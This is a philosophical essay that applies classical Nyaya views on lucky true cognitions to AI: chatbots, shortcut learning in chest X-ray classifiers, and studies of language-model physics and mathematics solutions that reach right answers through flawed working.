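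Gangesa also had to give up an argument for the existence of God. Udayana had reasoned that the Veda gives people knowledge, that its author must therefore have known what it says, and that only God could have known it. If testimony can give a listener knowledge that the speaker lacks, this argument fails. Gangesa believed in God and defended another argument for God's existence at length, so he was not looking for reasons to reject this one. That makes it more likely that he meant his new account of testimony seriously.

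The hearer still matters. Mathuranatha explains that a true sentence can be fit but produce no prama because the hearer doesn't recognise its fitness. For instance, someone with misleading evidence that the speaker is a liar will not believe the sentence.

### Jayadeva's extension to inference

Gangesa gave this answer only for testimony, so the case of the person looking at the mist still had to be explained by appeal to God. Jayadeva tried to give a similar answer for inference, and it took him several attempts.

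The most direct copy would make the virtue a true awareness that nothing rules out fire on the hill, which would leave the inference with nothing to prove. Nyaya authors hold that the absence of an absence of fire is simply fire, so to be aware that fire is not absent from the hill, the person would already have to be aware that there is fire there.

Jayadeva then considered a weaker requirement, that the person be correctly aware that being a hill is compatible with having fire. He rejected this too, because it seemed to add a sixth pseudo-reason to the traditional five. Mahesa Thakkura, who commented on Jayadeva, thought this worry was unfounded and that the new defect could count as a kind of rebutted reason.

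Jayadeva gave up the principle that only a prama can be a virtue. Das illustrates Jayadeva's reasoning with a man called Pierre. Someone correctly sees Pierre outside a café, goes in, and infers that he isn't inside, but the conclusion is false because Pierre has slipped in unnoticed. Someone else only has the illusion of seeing Pierre outside, makes the same inference, and is right. Since the truth of a conclusion can differ from the truth of the cognition that led to it, Jayadeva decided that a virtue is any positive factor that produces prama, whether or not it is prama itself.

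He finally proposes that the virtue in inference is a correct awareness that the site has something that the target pervades. The person who mistook mist for smoke judged that the hill has smoke, which fire pervades. The hill has no smoke, but this judgement includes the judgement that the hill has something that fire pervades. That part is true, because the hill has fire, and a place with fire always has something that fire pervades. The combining judgement is therefore partly true, and the true part is enough to produce a true conclusion.

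Later authors, including Visvanatha and Mahadeva Punatamakara, accepted versions of this. Mahadeva says explicitly that the combining judgement can be wrong about whether the site has the reason, or about whether the target pervades the reason, as long as the site has the target.

### Does the virtue explain anything beyond truth?

One objection to Mahadeva's wording is that if the virtue requires only that the site has the target, it seems to be the same as the truth of the conclusion.

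The objection also applies to Jayadeva's version. His condition is that the site *a* has some property *P* that the target *S* pervades, or ∃P(Pa ∧ ∀x(Px → Sx)). If *a* has such a property, then *a* has *S*. And if *a* has *S*, then *S* itself is such a property. The condition therefore holds exactly when the conclusion is true. Das notes this equivalence but doesn't treat it as a problem. Fitness has the same feature, because a sentence is fit exactly when it is true.

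Jayadeva's virtue does not help a person check a conclusion, because nobody can establish that the hill has something that fire pervades without also establishing that it has fire. The older virtues could be checked separately from the conclusion, since somebody could find out whether the man had looked in the next room without finding out whether there was a pot in it.

Jayadeva's account does explain a little. The person must make a combining judgement, so someone who shouts "Fire!" for no reason doesn't have the virtue. Jayadeva also shows how truth gets from the last step to the conclusion, because the true part of the judgement is the part the conclusion needs. But he doesn't explain how a person looking at mist came to make a judgement with that truth in it, and the only answer is that there happened to be a fire.

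Jayadeva could reply that he never set out to explain this. He wanted to reconcile the definition of prama with the thesis that its causes could not have produced an error, and in a sense he succeeded. If the combining judgement is true in the relevant part, the conclusion can't be false. But this works only because the description of the cause already includes a truth. If we describe the same event as "taking mist for smoke", it could easily have led to an error. The later account of the virtues therefore comes close to the circularity that Sriharsa found in defining prama by its source.

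### Did Gangesa accept the lucky hearers?

According to Das, P. K. Mukhopadhyay (in a 1992 book) and Stephen Phillips (in a 2012 book) deny that Gangesa counted these cognitions as prama.

Mukhopadhyay argues that, for Nyaya authors, a sentence is a pramana only if its speaker has the right virtues. This describes the early view well, but Gangesa replaced that requirement. Phillips argues that the hearer has to be aware of the speaker's intention, which is missing in these cases. Gangesa does say in one place that testimony depends on intention, which gives Phillips some support. Das replies with two suggestions from the commentator Rucidatta: either the hearer grasps God's intention through the sentence's fitness, or the requirement doesn't apply to parrots and the like. The second seems better, because the first brings back God, whom Gangesa's own answer was meant to do without.

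The texts favour Das on these two cases. Gangesa raises the mistaken deceiver against the Mimamsa view because he thinks the deceiver's sentence is a pramana, and he repeats in his own solution that a sentence that agrees with the facts is one. His son Vardhamana drew the same conclusion about the deceiver. Phillips himself writes in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Gangesa that a hearer doesn't always need to know the speaker's intention, and that later authors tended to disagree with Gangesa about this. That removes much of the support for Phillips's 2012 argument.

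The entry also discusses a parrot, and denies that someone who hears it gains knowledge by testimony. But this hearer knows that the sounds come from a parrot, and so doesn't put them together as a sentence, whereas Das's hearer thinks a friend is talking. Both verdicts can be right because the cases differ.

Phillips still does not accept that lucky truths are knowledge. He remarks in *Reply to Vaidya, Guhe, and Williams on the Bloomsbury Translation* that some later Nyaya authors "apparently took absurd positions on epistemic luck". He seems to rely mainly on Gangesa's general statements about sources, and Das on what Gangesa says about particular lucky cases. The particular cases are probably the better guide, because in them the definition conflicts with the doctrine about sources and Gangesa had to choose between the two.

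### Believing a chatbot

Nyaya authors did not write about machines, so applying their views to a chatbot goes beyond the texts. Suppose a student copies the tank question and its four options into a chatbot. The chatbot picks "15 minutes" because it is the only option with a unit, and replies that the tank takes 15 minutes to empty. The student believes this, and it is true.

By the early standard, the student doesn't gain prama, because the chatbot relied on a deviating reason and so has not settled the matter by any pramana. The early authors would also require the speaker to want to tell the truth. If chatbots don't want anything, this requirement would rule out all their answers, even those they reach by dividing correctly. Anyone applying the early view to chatbots would have to relax it, perhaps by looking to the developers' intentions, much as Ghosh looks to the parrot's trainer.

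On Gangesa's view, the student gains prama because the sentence is fit, and the student understands it and has no reason to doubt it. It makes no difference whether the chatbot divided 240 by 16, looked for a unit, or produced the words at random.

If the chatbot isn't aware of anything, it has no cognition and therefore no prama. For Gangesa, the student can still have prama, just as the hearer can learn about the pot from a parrot that knows nothing about pots. If someone credits the chatbot with cognitions, Jayadeva's account would make its answer prama too. "15 minutes" is the right option, so it must have some property that only right options have, even though having a unit is not that property. The early authors would say that neither the student nor the chatbot has prama.

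The parrot was right once, by chance, but the chatbot will be right on every item that has the same slip in its options. A student who asks it all hundred questions will get a hundred true answers and, on Gangesa's view, will have learned a hundred things. But if the student then asks about a real tank, without giving the chatbot options to choose from, the answer may be wrong. Gangesa's account settles whether the student has learned something from a given answer, but not whether to rely on the chatbot for the next one. The early question of whether the speaker has a proper way of finding out is more useful for deciding that.

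The case changes if the student doubts the chatbot, as many people already do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Nyaya authors expect a person who doubts a cognition to check it, for instance by looking for support from another source. The student could divide 240 by 16 and would then know the answer by inference, without trusting the chatbot.

A more cautious student might treat the chatbot as a parrot and refuse to take its word, but still reason that it is usually right about such questions and so is probably right about this one. This is an inference whose reason, the chatbot's reply, is deviating because chatbots sometimes say false things. The early authors would not accept this inference as a source of prama. Jayadeva would accept a true conclusion from such an inference as prama, if the student drew that conclusion outright and didn't just think it probable.

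The student might also infer that the chatbot must understand the question because its answer is fluent and correct. Gangesa discusses a very similar inference. *There is only “Philosophy”* (Freschi 2017) describes how Buddhists and the Vaisesika school tried to reduce testimony to inference, while Nyaya and Mimamsa treated it as a source in its own right. In Gangesa's version, the Vaisesika philosopher says that a hearer notices that the words are grammatical, close together and fit together in meaning, and infers that the speaker was aware of what they mean. The Nyaya opponent replies with the example of a parrot that says something true. The parrot's words meet all three conditions but it has no such awareness, so the reason is deviating.

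The Vaisesika philosopher tried to save the inference by saying that God was aware of what the parrot's words mean. Even if God was, that would not show that the parrot was aware of it too. Similarly, the student can know that the tank takes 15 minutes to empty without having good reason to think the chatbot understood the question.

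## The X-ray classifier that recognised the hospital

Someone who has seen many cows with horns decides that all horned animals are cows. This person then sees a horned animal in the distance and infers that it is a cow, which it is.

The person who took mist for smoke applied a true rule to a false observation. Here the observation is true, but the rule that horned animals are cows is false, since goats have horns too. Das classes the horns as a deviating reason, one that also occurs without the target. As with the mist, the early Nyaya authors would deny that the conclusion is prama, and Gangesa would accept that it is. An opponent could object that the person has confused cowhood with another property that does go with all horns. The Mimamsa philosopher in Gangesa's text answers that the cognition would then be wrong only in that respect, and would still be prama insofar as it attributes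 cowhood to the animal.

Machine learning systems also learn rules from examples, and a poor choice of examples can mislead them in much the same way.

### Hidden conditions

Guha explains in *The Nyāya School of Indian Philosophy* that the reason in a pervasion must never appear in cases known to lack the target. The person in the example had looked at plenty of cows but apparently no goats.

More observations help, but they don't guarantee the rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gangesa admitted that even hundreds might not be enough. For example, iron scratches many things made of earth, but it doesn't scratch diamond, which also counts as earth. He still thought that people know many of these rules, called pervasions, because knowledge doesn't require freedom from every possible doubt. People who say they doubt that fire causes smoke still light a fire when they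 want smoke.

A quicker way to expose a false pervasion is to find a hidden condition (*upadhi*), something else that must be present for the reason and the target to go together. Suppose someone has only seen fires of damp wood and concludes that wherever there is fire, there is smoke. *Nyaya Theory of Knowledge* explains that whether a fire smokes depends on moisture in the fuel. *History of Indian Philosophy* points out that without wet wood there can be fire without smoke, but not smoke without fire, so the standard inference from smoke to fire is unaffected.

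The traditional definition has two clauses. If H is the reason and S the target, then U is a hidden condition when

1. everything that has the target has U: ∀x(Sx → Ux)
2. something that has the reason lacks U: ∃x(Hx ∧ ¬Ux)

Here H is fire, S is smoke and U is wet fuel. By the second clause, there is a fire whose fuel is dry. If it smoked, its fuel would be wet, by the first clause. So it doesn't smoke, and the rule has an exception: ∃x(Hx ∧ ¬Sx). Someone can work this out without having seen a smokeless fire. In the horns example, the dewlap could serve as the hidden condition, since every cow has one and many horned animals don't.

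Adding the hidden condition to the reason can also repair the inference, because fire together with wet fuel does prove smoke. The encyclopedia gives a modern example. Someone who has often seen Al lose his temper expects another outburst, but has overlooked that Al only does this with Belle, who is away. The rule about Al is false in general but may hold when he is with Belle. The observer made a mistake in overlooking Belle's role, but the reason itself was already flawed.

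### Pneumonia, COVID-19 and the source of the image

*Reliability in Machine Learning*, by Grote, Genin and Sullivan, gives an example of a shortcut in which a model classifies diseases by the annotations in the margins of medical images.

John Zech and colleagues published a study of this problem in 2018. They trained neural networks to detect pneumonia, using 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York, and a group of hospitals in Indiana. They then tested each network on new images from the hospitals that had supplied its training data and on images from other hospitals. In three of the five comparisons, the network did significantly worse on the images from other hospitals.

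A network's AUC is the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with pneumonia than to a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect network gets 1. A network trained on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two hospital systems, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

Of the two training collections, pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. When the collections were combined, roughly nine in ten pneumonia images therefore came from Mount Sinai, while about four in five of the others came from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH image, without looking at any lungs, gave an AUC of 0.861.

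The researchers trained a network to identify which hospital system an image came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from each system. Heat maps, which show the parts of an image that influence a network's output, highlighted the corners among other areas. Technicians often place a metal token there to mark the patient's left or right side, and the tokens differ between hospitals.

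This shows that the information was available, but not that the pneumonia network used it. Better evidence comes from a further experiment, in which the researchers selected training images to vary only the rate of pneumonia at the two hospitals. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new images from the training hospitals. When one hospital had ten times the rate of the other, the network did better at the training hospitals but not in Indiana.

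Alex DeGrave and colleagues found a more extreme case in 2021, in systems built to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. According to Vandenburgh's *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023), the COVID-positive training images came from a collection on GitHub and the COVID-negative images came from NIH. A network could do well just by learning to tell the two collections apart. The networks had an AUC above 0.99 on new images from the same sources, but it fell below 0.8 on images from other hospitals.

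The researchers used interpretability methods to find which parts of the images mattered to the network, and these highlighted areas outside the lungs, such as the space above the patient's shoulders. They used these findings to generate test images that combined healthy lungs with background features from COVID patients. The network did worse on these images. This is stronger evidence than the highlighting alone because it shows that the background could change the network's answer.

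In 2025 Jacob Kauffmann and colleagues found that the same problem is widespread in unsupervised models, which learn from images without labels and which other developers then adapt to particular tasks. They call it the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. One model for medical images judged pairs of X-rays to be similar partly because both had writing on them. A hospital that builds a classifier on such a model could inherit the shortcut, even if its own training data are sound.

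### How well the Nyaya terms fit

The pneumonia network was given an X-ray, and its shortcut has the parts of a Nyaya inference. Models that answer questions about images they have never received need a different description.

| Case | Site | Reason | Target | Hidden condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horns | The distant animal | Having horns | Being a cow | Having a dewlap |
| Fire | The hearth | Having fire | Having smoke | Wet fuel |
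| X-ray | The image | The hospital's mark | Showing pneumonia | Showing inflamed lungs |

Inflamed lungs meet both clauses of the definition, since they appear in every image that shows pneumonia but are absent from many images with the hospital's mark. Wet fuel smokes only when there is a fire, so fire still contributes to the inference after wet fuel is added as a condition. But the hospital's mark contributes nothing once inflamed lungs are added, because they are evidence of pneumonia with or without it.

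Belonging to the training collection does not fit the definition of the hidden condition. It fails the first clause, because many people with pneumonia have never had an X-ray in that collection. It does capture what went wrong, since the mark goes with the disease in that collection and not elsewhere.

Probability is another problem for the comparison. About 10% of images in the combined NIH and Mount Sinai collection showed pneumonia, but among those with a Mount Sinai mark the figure was 34%. The mark is useful evidence, but it doesn't meet the requirement of pervasion, which allows no exceptions, because two-thirds of the images that had it showed no pneumonia. The network didn't need an exceptionless rule. It could add a little to an image's score for the mark and a little more for a shadow on the lung. A Nyaya inference concludes outright that there is fire on the hill, and has no step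 that only makes fire more likely.

The COVID-19 networks are closer to the person who saw the horns. If every positive image in the training data comes from one collection and every negative image from another, the first collection's mark always accompanies the disease, just as horns always accompanied cows. The rule proves false only on images from other sources. Nyaya authors would call the mark a deviating reason. In the pneumonia study, that term fits the mark but doesn't describe how the network used it.

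A network may also rely on both the mark and the lungs, so an evaluator can't tell from a correct diagnosis which was responsible. For any one image, the evaluator can remove the mark and see whether the diagnosis changes. If it doesn't, the mark probably made little difference for that image, even if the network relies on it for others.

### Right answers that could easily have been wrong

Gangesa would count a correct diagnosis as prama however the network reached it, provided the network had cognitions at all. Vandenburgh asks instead whether the doctor who believes the diagnosis knows it is true.

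Reliabilism, a familiar answer, holds that a belief is justified if the process behind it has a high probability of producing true beliefs. For someone who believes whatever a classifier reports, that probability is the classifier's accuracy in the relevant situations. Vandenburgh accepts that high accuracy can justify a belief, but argues that it isn't enough for knowledge. Someone who reads 8:14 on a stopped clock at 8:14 has a justified true belief about the time, but doesn't know the time.

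The clock is only a partial comparison, because reading a clock is normally a good method and this person was unlucky with the clock. With a shortcut, the method itself depends on luck. Vandenburgh therefore prefers the case of the Blue Bus company, which runs 80% of the buses in a city. A bus causes a crash, and nobody knows who owns it. Blaming the company would be right in most such cases, but nobody could know from the 80% figure alone that the company was responsible. Similarly, if 2% of patients have a disease, a classifier that always reports "no disease" is 98% accurate, but its reports don't depend on anything about the individual patient.

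Vandenburgh uses the safety condition to explain what is missing. A belief is safe if it is true in all similar situations in which the person would still hold it. Suppose a doctor believes a network's correct diagnosis of COVID-19, which the network based on the space above the patient's shoulders. The network could have given a healthy patient in the same position the same diagnosis, so the doctor's belief is true but unsafe.

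Shortcut detection helps us assess safety by identifying the similar situations to check. Vandenburgh gives the example of a classifier that tells gulls from warblers by whether there is water in the background. To test it, we keep the water and replace the gull with a warbler. If the classifier still labels the image a gull, its correct answer about the original picture was unsafe.

"Similar" here describes situations, not pixels. Most of the pixels change if a patient stands a few centimetres to one side, but the situation is nearly the same. If a hacker replaces a healthy patient's X-ray with a copy of a sick patient's, the two images are identical, but the situations are very different. Nobody has yet turned this kind of similarity into a formula, so applying the condition takes judgement.

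Finding that a classifier uses an irrelevant feature doesn't prove that its answers are unsafe. Vandenburgh describes a model that receives two numbers, x and y, each either 0 or 1, and has to identify x. The value of y is irrelevant, but the model calculates z = x + 0.3xy and outputs 1 if z is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Since z is 0 when x is 0, and either 1 or 1.3 when x is 1, the model is always right. An interpretability method would correctly show that y affects the calculation, even though y never changes the answer.

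Whether an answer is safe can also depend on the hospital. A classifier might detect COVID-19 well but mistake SARS for it. Where SARS is very rare, the classifier's diagnoses of COVID-19 may be safe. In a hospital with many SARS patients, even a correct diagnosis is unsafe, because the patient could easily have had SARS. In Nyaya, by contrast, a pervasion either holds or doesn't, regardless of the hospital.

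Philosophers disagree about how strict the safety condition should be. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* distinguishes strong safety, which requires a belief to be true in all the closest situations where the person holds it, from weak safety, which requires it to be true in the overwhelming majority of them. Strong safety is closer to pervasion because it allows no exceptions among those situations. But it has the odd result that someone could know that something is a blue barn without knowing that it is a barn. Suppose a county has a few real barns, some red and some blue, and many fake ones, all red. If Mary looks at a real blue barn, her belief that it is a blue barn is strongly safe, because there are no blue fakes, but her belief that it is a barn is not.

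Weak safety has the opposite problem of being too easy to meet. Someone who believes before the draw that a lottery ticket will lose is right in nearly all similar situations, but many philosophers deny that this person knows it. A classifier that errs once in ten thousand similar cases would also pass the weak test. Almost any classifier in use would probably fail the strong test.

Vandenburgh thinks this matters in practice because people need knowledge before they can stop inquiring and act. That is plausible for a court deciding whether to punish a bus company, but less so for a doctor, who may properly start treatment on a strong probability while waiting for another test.

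### The reliabilist reply

A reliabilist can accept the findings of the X-ray studies and still see no need for a safety condition. The COVID-19 networks did badly in new hospitals, so they were unreliable there, and that is reason enough not to use them. On this view, evidence that a network uses the space above the shoulders matters only if it means the network will make more mistakes.

Reliabilists don't have to take a test score at face value either. As Grote and colleagues explain, the usual statistical guarantees cover new cases drawn from the same distribution as the test data, and patients at another hospital may not fit that distribution. Computational reliabilism, a version of the view for computer models, therefore calls for formal checks and benchmark results, tests under varied conditions, a history of successful use, and the confidence of relevant experts. Grote and colleagues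 worry that the last two assume what they are supposed to establish. A history of use and experts' trust are good evidence where a field has settled standards for using a tool, but machine learning is disrupting those standards in medicine and elsewhere.

They also report a proposal by Stefan Buijsman that narrows the gap between the two sides. Buijsman holds that a process needs to be reliable only in circumstances similar to the actual one, but that the range of those circumstances must be large enough to make the connection between input and output non-accidental. Under this rule, a high average over all patients can't make up for frequent errors about patients like the one being diagnosed, which is most of what the safety condition was meant to ensure.

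### A shortcut that never fails in use

The two sides still seem to disagree about a shortcut that keeps working. Vandenburgh says the bird classifier could be very reliable in the real world, since gulls usually appear near water and warblers over land, but that its answers would still be unsafe because it would call a warbler over water a gull.

This seems inconsistent with how Vandenburgh treats other cases. Vandenburgh argues that a classifier doesn't have to withstand every attack an adversary could devise, because unlikely situations don't count as similar. The confusion with SARS matters only where SARS is common enough. By the same standard, a warbler over water should matter only where warblers appear over water often enough. Vandenburgh acknowledges that birds and backgrounds aren't independent, but suggests treating them as if they were because someone can change one without the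 other. But being able to edit a photograph doesn't show that the scene in it could easily have occurred. If warblers practically never appear over water where people use the classifier, its answers there look safe.

Safe answers could still be right by luck. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a case by Avram Hiller and Ram Neta in which Smith wrongly believes that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown won't win a Grammy. Smith knows nothing about Brown, who has no musical talent. The conclusion therefore could not easily have been false, but Smith is right by luck. This is a problem for the view that a safe true belief is always knowledge, and it suggests that a shortcut could give safe answers without giving knowledge.

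In Nyaya terms, whether the shortcut is a valid reason depends on whether it has an exception anywhere. A single warbler over a lake makes water a deviating reason, even if nobody ever points the classifier at that lake. But a narrower reason might have no exceptions. Water behind the bird in a picture from this nature reserve could prove that the bird is a gull, just as fire with wet fuel proves smoke. Someone who knows about the restriction can reason well from the narrower rule, but the classifier applies the broad rule and will go on applying it outside the reserve.

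If a feature has no exceptions anywhere, using it seems legitimate. Smoke is only a sign of fire, but Nyaya authors don't object to inferring fire from it without seeing the flames. A pattern in X-rays that went with pneumonia in every hospital, and didn't depend on some further condition, would be a good reason to infer pneumonia even if no radiologist had ever noticed it. Grote and colleagues point out that outside the obvious cases, researchers often know too little about causes to tell a spurious relationship from a meaningful one, so they have to find out by trial and error, with data from other settings and help from experts in the field.

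Most useful shortcuts probably lie between these extremes. Suppose a hospital uses its portable scanner only for patients too ill to leave their beds, and a network learns that the scanner's images usually show pneumonia. The network may be accurate for years, and a reliabilist would not object to it. But its accuracy depends on how the hospital uses the scanner. If the staff start using the scanner for routine check-ups, the network may begin to report pneumonia in healthy people.

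## Correct physics and mathematics answers with errors in the working

A network that classifies X-rays gives no reasons for its diagnosis, so researchers have to work out which features it used. A language model that solves a physics problem usually writes out its working, which a reader can check for mistakes. Sometimes the working contains an error but the answer is still right. This resembles the case of the person who mistook mist for smoke only if the answer depended on the error.

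Suppose a system correctly divides 240 by 16 to find that a tank empties in 15 minutes, then adds that this is 1,000 seconds. The remark is false, since 15 minutes is 900 seconds, but the answer doesn't depend on it. If the system had misread both numbers and still got 15, the error would be load-bearing, meaning that the argument for the final answer depends on the step containing the error.

### Errors in 237 physics solutions

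Yeadon and colleagues looked for both kinds of error in solutions to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions. They kept 79 questions that had an exact answer and needed several steps of reasoning, after dropping those they found to be badly posed. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered every question once in numbered steps, giving 237 solutions, and the researchers planted no errors in them.

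Any false claim about the problem, about physics or mathematics, or about the solution's earlier steps counted as an error. Leaving out a proof didn't count. Trying an approach and dropping it didn't count either, unless the model made a false claim along the way.

Physicists labelled 174 of the solutions, and two language models labelled all 237 by debating each other. The lead author then settled the disagreements without seeing who had proposed which label. Of the solutions, 130 had a right answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but at least one false step. So about one in six of the 154 right answers had an error in the working.

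The figure of 24 is fairly rough. Among solutions labelled by both the physicists and the models, the two agreed on whether the answer was right in 95.6% of cases, but on whether the working contained an error in only 79.3%. The lead author had to decide the label for 16 of the 24. The labelling also drew on the correct answers, which may have made subtle errors easier to miss in solutions that reached them.

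### What the 24 errors did

In eight of the 24 solutions, the model made the error while exploring an approach, or corrected it before reaching the conclusion. One problem was to find the largest possible Choi rank, a quantity that describes a quantum channel. The model wrote that the rank was 1 in a certain case. Several steps later it calculated the rank properly, got a different value, and used the correct bound from then on.

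Seven errors were in extra claims that the question didn't ask about. For example, one question asked for the amplitude of a wave after it passes through a slab whose properties change over time. The model misdescribed the wave in a way that affects its phase but not its amplitude.

Another seven were numerical or algebraic errors that did not change the conclusion. In one, the model put the same wrong factor into two formulas that it then combined. The factor could only be 1 or −1, so it cancelled out.

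Only two of the 24 solutions had an error in a step that the answer depended on. One question asked what changes in a mathematical model of a violin when the player puts a mute on the bridge, including whether the last parameter in a certain group goes up or down. That parameter was a resonance frequency, but the language model justified its answer of "down" by saying that an amplitude decreases, and the amplitude was a different parameter in the group. The answer was right because a mute adds mass, which lowers the frequency too.

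The other question came from the theory of extra dimensions, in which a field such as gravity can have a series of massive forms. Numbers called eigenvalues determine their masses, and the task was to count the eigenvalues below 14. The language model wrongly inferred from a symmetry that every nonzero eigenvalue occurs exactly twice, and it also used a wrong frequency in its estimate. It counted zero and one pair, for a total of three. The two eigenvalues it treated as equal are actually about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the total was correct.

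The eigenvalue case resembles mistaking mist for smoke. The model relied on two eigenvalues being exactly equal when they weren't, so its reason was unproved. Its correct answer was also a fragile success in Ganeri's sense. If the question had been how many eigenvalues are below 11.82, the correct answer would have been two, but a model that treated the pair as equal could only have answered one or three.

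The violin case is harder to classify. If the language model confused the frequency with the amplitude, its reason was unproved, because the last parameter in the group isn't an amplitude. If it relied on the rule that a falling amplitude always means a falling frequency, the reason was deviating. The written solution may not show which of these happened, or even how the model reached its answer.

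### Four ways of scoring the same solutions

Nyaya authors disagreed about lucky truths, so they would probably differ over how to score these solutions. The table applies the Nyaya views to counts from Yeadon and colleagues, who don't discuss Nyaya or score the solutions by these rules.

| What a solution needs in order to pass | Solutions that pass | Share of 237 | Closest Nyaya view |
|---|---|---|---|
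| A true answer | 154 | 65.0% | Gangesa |
| A true answer and no load-bearing failure | 152 | 64.1% | Early Nyaya, on a lenient reading |
| A true answer, no load-bearing failure, and no numerical or algebraic error of the kind described | 145 | 61.2% | Early Nyaya |
| A true answer and no false step anywhere | 130 | 54.9% | None |

Both lucky answers meet Gangesa's definition of true cognition, because the violin's frequency does go down and three eigenvalues are below 14. This assumes that the model has cognitions and didn't just recall the answers. The same 154 answers would also meet Jayadeva's condition on inference, which holds whenever the conclusion is true.

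The early authors would reject the two lucky answers because the reasons were bad. It is less clear what they would do with the seven numerical errors. As Das reads them, a conclusion is prama only if the earlier steps of the inference are too. The model with the wrong factor derived its answer from two false formulas, so the answer fails this test even though the errors cancelled. That is why 145 seems the closest match.

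Some of the seven might still pass. In the *LogiNumSynth* example, the model used a wrong number, but its argument only required a later result to be greater than −69. If its reason was that the result was positive, that reason was true, and the early authors could accept the inference. The early Nyaya score is therefore from 145 to 152, depending on what each of the seven arguments required.

Requiring every step to be true is stricter than either view. Suppose someone sees real smoke on a hill, wrongly remarks that it is the highest hill in the district, and infers that there is fire on it. The remark is a false cognition, so it isn't prama. But the reason for inferring fire is the smoke, and Nyaya authors look for defects in the reason. By Gangesa's test, noticing a defect in the reason stops the inference, but someone who learns that another hill is higher can still infer fire.

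The solution about the wave in the slab also passes this test, because correcting the model's false remark about the phase doesn't change the argument about the amplitude. The remark still matters to claims about the model's ability to understand such waves, because the model might well have got the phase wrong if the question had asked for it.

The old disagreement about luck makes little difference to the score on these solutions. Moving from Gangesa's rule to the strictest version of the early rule lowers the score by 3.8 percentage points, while counting every false step lowers it by 10.1. Mistakes in the answer key may matter more than luck. The researchers closely reviewed 99 questions and judged that 16 had an incorrect or physically defective reference answer. They corrected the key for 14 of the 79 questions they used, which affects the marking of 42 solutions. Outcome scoring gives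 credit to an answer that matches a false key, but no Nyaya author would call that answer prama.

### Olympiad answers and a different standard

*Right Is Not Enough* found a much higher proportion of flawed solutions. On 146 olympiad-type problems, 80.1% of the answers were correct, but only 39.7% of the solutions had sound reasoning. The results varied by source.

| Source of problems | Problems | Right answers | Right answers with sound reasoning |
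|---|---|---|---|
| China Mathematical Olympiad, preliminary contest | 59 | 52 | 28 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| OpenMathReasoning, a collection drawn partly from an online forum | 56 | 52 | 30 |

Thus 88 of the 146 solutions had unsound reasoning, but 59 of those 88 still reached the right answer. In the physics study, 24 of the 107 solutions with an error did. Wrong reasoning would be unlikely to reach the right answer two times in three on problems with many possible answers, so many of the olympiad solutions judged unsound were probably incomplete rather than wrong.

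The marking rules support this. For the olympiad problems, every step had to follow logically from the problem and the earlier steps, with no gaps. Graduate students with experience of mathematical competitions checked the solutions in three rounds. Their category "solution by guess" included solutions in which the model found a pattern in a few cases but didn't prove that it continued. The physics researchers would not count a plausible claim as an error merely because the model left out the proof.

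Nyaya authors might side with the physics researchers, since a model that checks several cases and correctly generalises has learned a rule much as people learn that smoke means fire. A mathematics examiner wants a proof that covers all cases, so a solution can fail the examiner's standard without relying on a pseudo-reason. If the model relied on a false pattern and still got the right answer, the early authors would reject the solution too.

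### Why the figures don't make a trend

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model. Using the language model Claude as the judge, they found flawed reasoning in 26.28% of the correct responses.

In one of their examples, four coins should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, but one is counterfeit and has a different weight. The question is how many weighings on a balance are needed to find the counterfeit. The model began by weighing the 1 and 2 gram coins against the 3 and 5 gram coins. Genuine coins would put 3 grams on one side and 8 on the other, so the scale would tip whether or not one of them was counterfeit. The model still drew several conclusions from the result, then correctly answered that two weighings are enough.

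Ye and colleagues use a simple formula to show how such cases raise a score. Let α be the probability that a model reasons validly, and ε the probability that invalid reasoning still gives the right answer. If valid reasoning always gives the right answer, the expected score is

α + ε(1 − α).

The second term is the part that comes from flawed reasoning. Its share of all the right answers is

ε(1 − α) / (α + ε(1 − α)).

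Suppose that ε, the chance that flawed reasoning reaches the right answer, is 0.2. If a model reasons validly on 90% of the questions, about 2% of its right answers will rest on flawed reasoning. On harder questions, where the same model reasons validly only 30% of the time, that share rises to about 32%, although ε is unchanged. On the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, where none of the reasoning was sound, the share was necessarily 100%.

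If developers train a model by rewarding it only for right answers, they reward the flawed solutions in the second term along with the sound ones.

Flawed working appeared in 50%, 26% and 16% of right answers in the three studies, but the studies differ too much for these figures to show that models have improved, though they may well have. The olympiad solutions came from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, the next set from a much smaller model, and the physics solutions from leading models of 2026. The problems also differed in subject and difficulty. The olympiad graders penalised gaps, while the physics researchers looked for false claims. Even with the same models and problems, those two standards could produce very different proportions.

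### Slips behind nearly perfect scores

Comparing models on the same questions avoids most of these difficulties. For *ENGTRACE*, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) wrote 150 templates for engineering problems, each of which generates new problems by changing the numbers. The program that generates a problem also calculates every intermediate quantity, so the researchers can check a model's working against known values. They tested eleven models on 15 problems from each template.

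The best models gave correct answers at nearly the same rate, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scoring 98.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 scoring 98.7%. But an automatic check of the arithmetic flagged at least one calculation in 14.3% of Claude Sonnet 5's correct answers, compared with 0.6% of DeepSeek's. The highest rate was 23.2%. Experts reached a decision on 189 of the flags and confirmed 171 as real slips.

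Many of these slips could be very small. The check flags any printed result that isn't a correct rounding of the calculation before it, so one wrong final digit is enough. If a system wrote that 240 ÷ 16 = 15.01 and then answered "15 minutes", the check would flag it. Models that show more arithmetic also have more results that can be flagged, and Claude Sonnet 5 showed more than DeepSeek did. The number of flags therefore doesn't measure how many answers were lucky. Most of the flagged slips are probably more like the seven numerical errors in the physics study than like the violin or eigenvalue cases.

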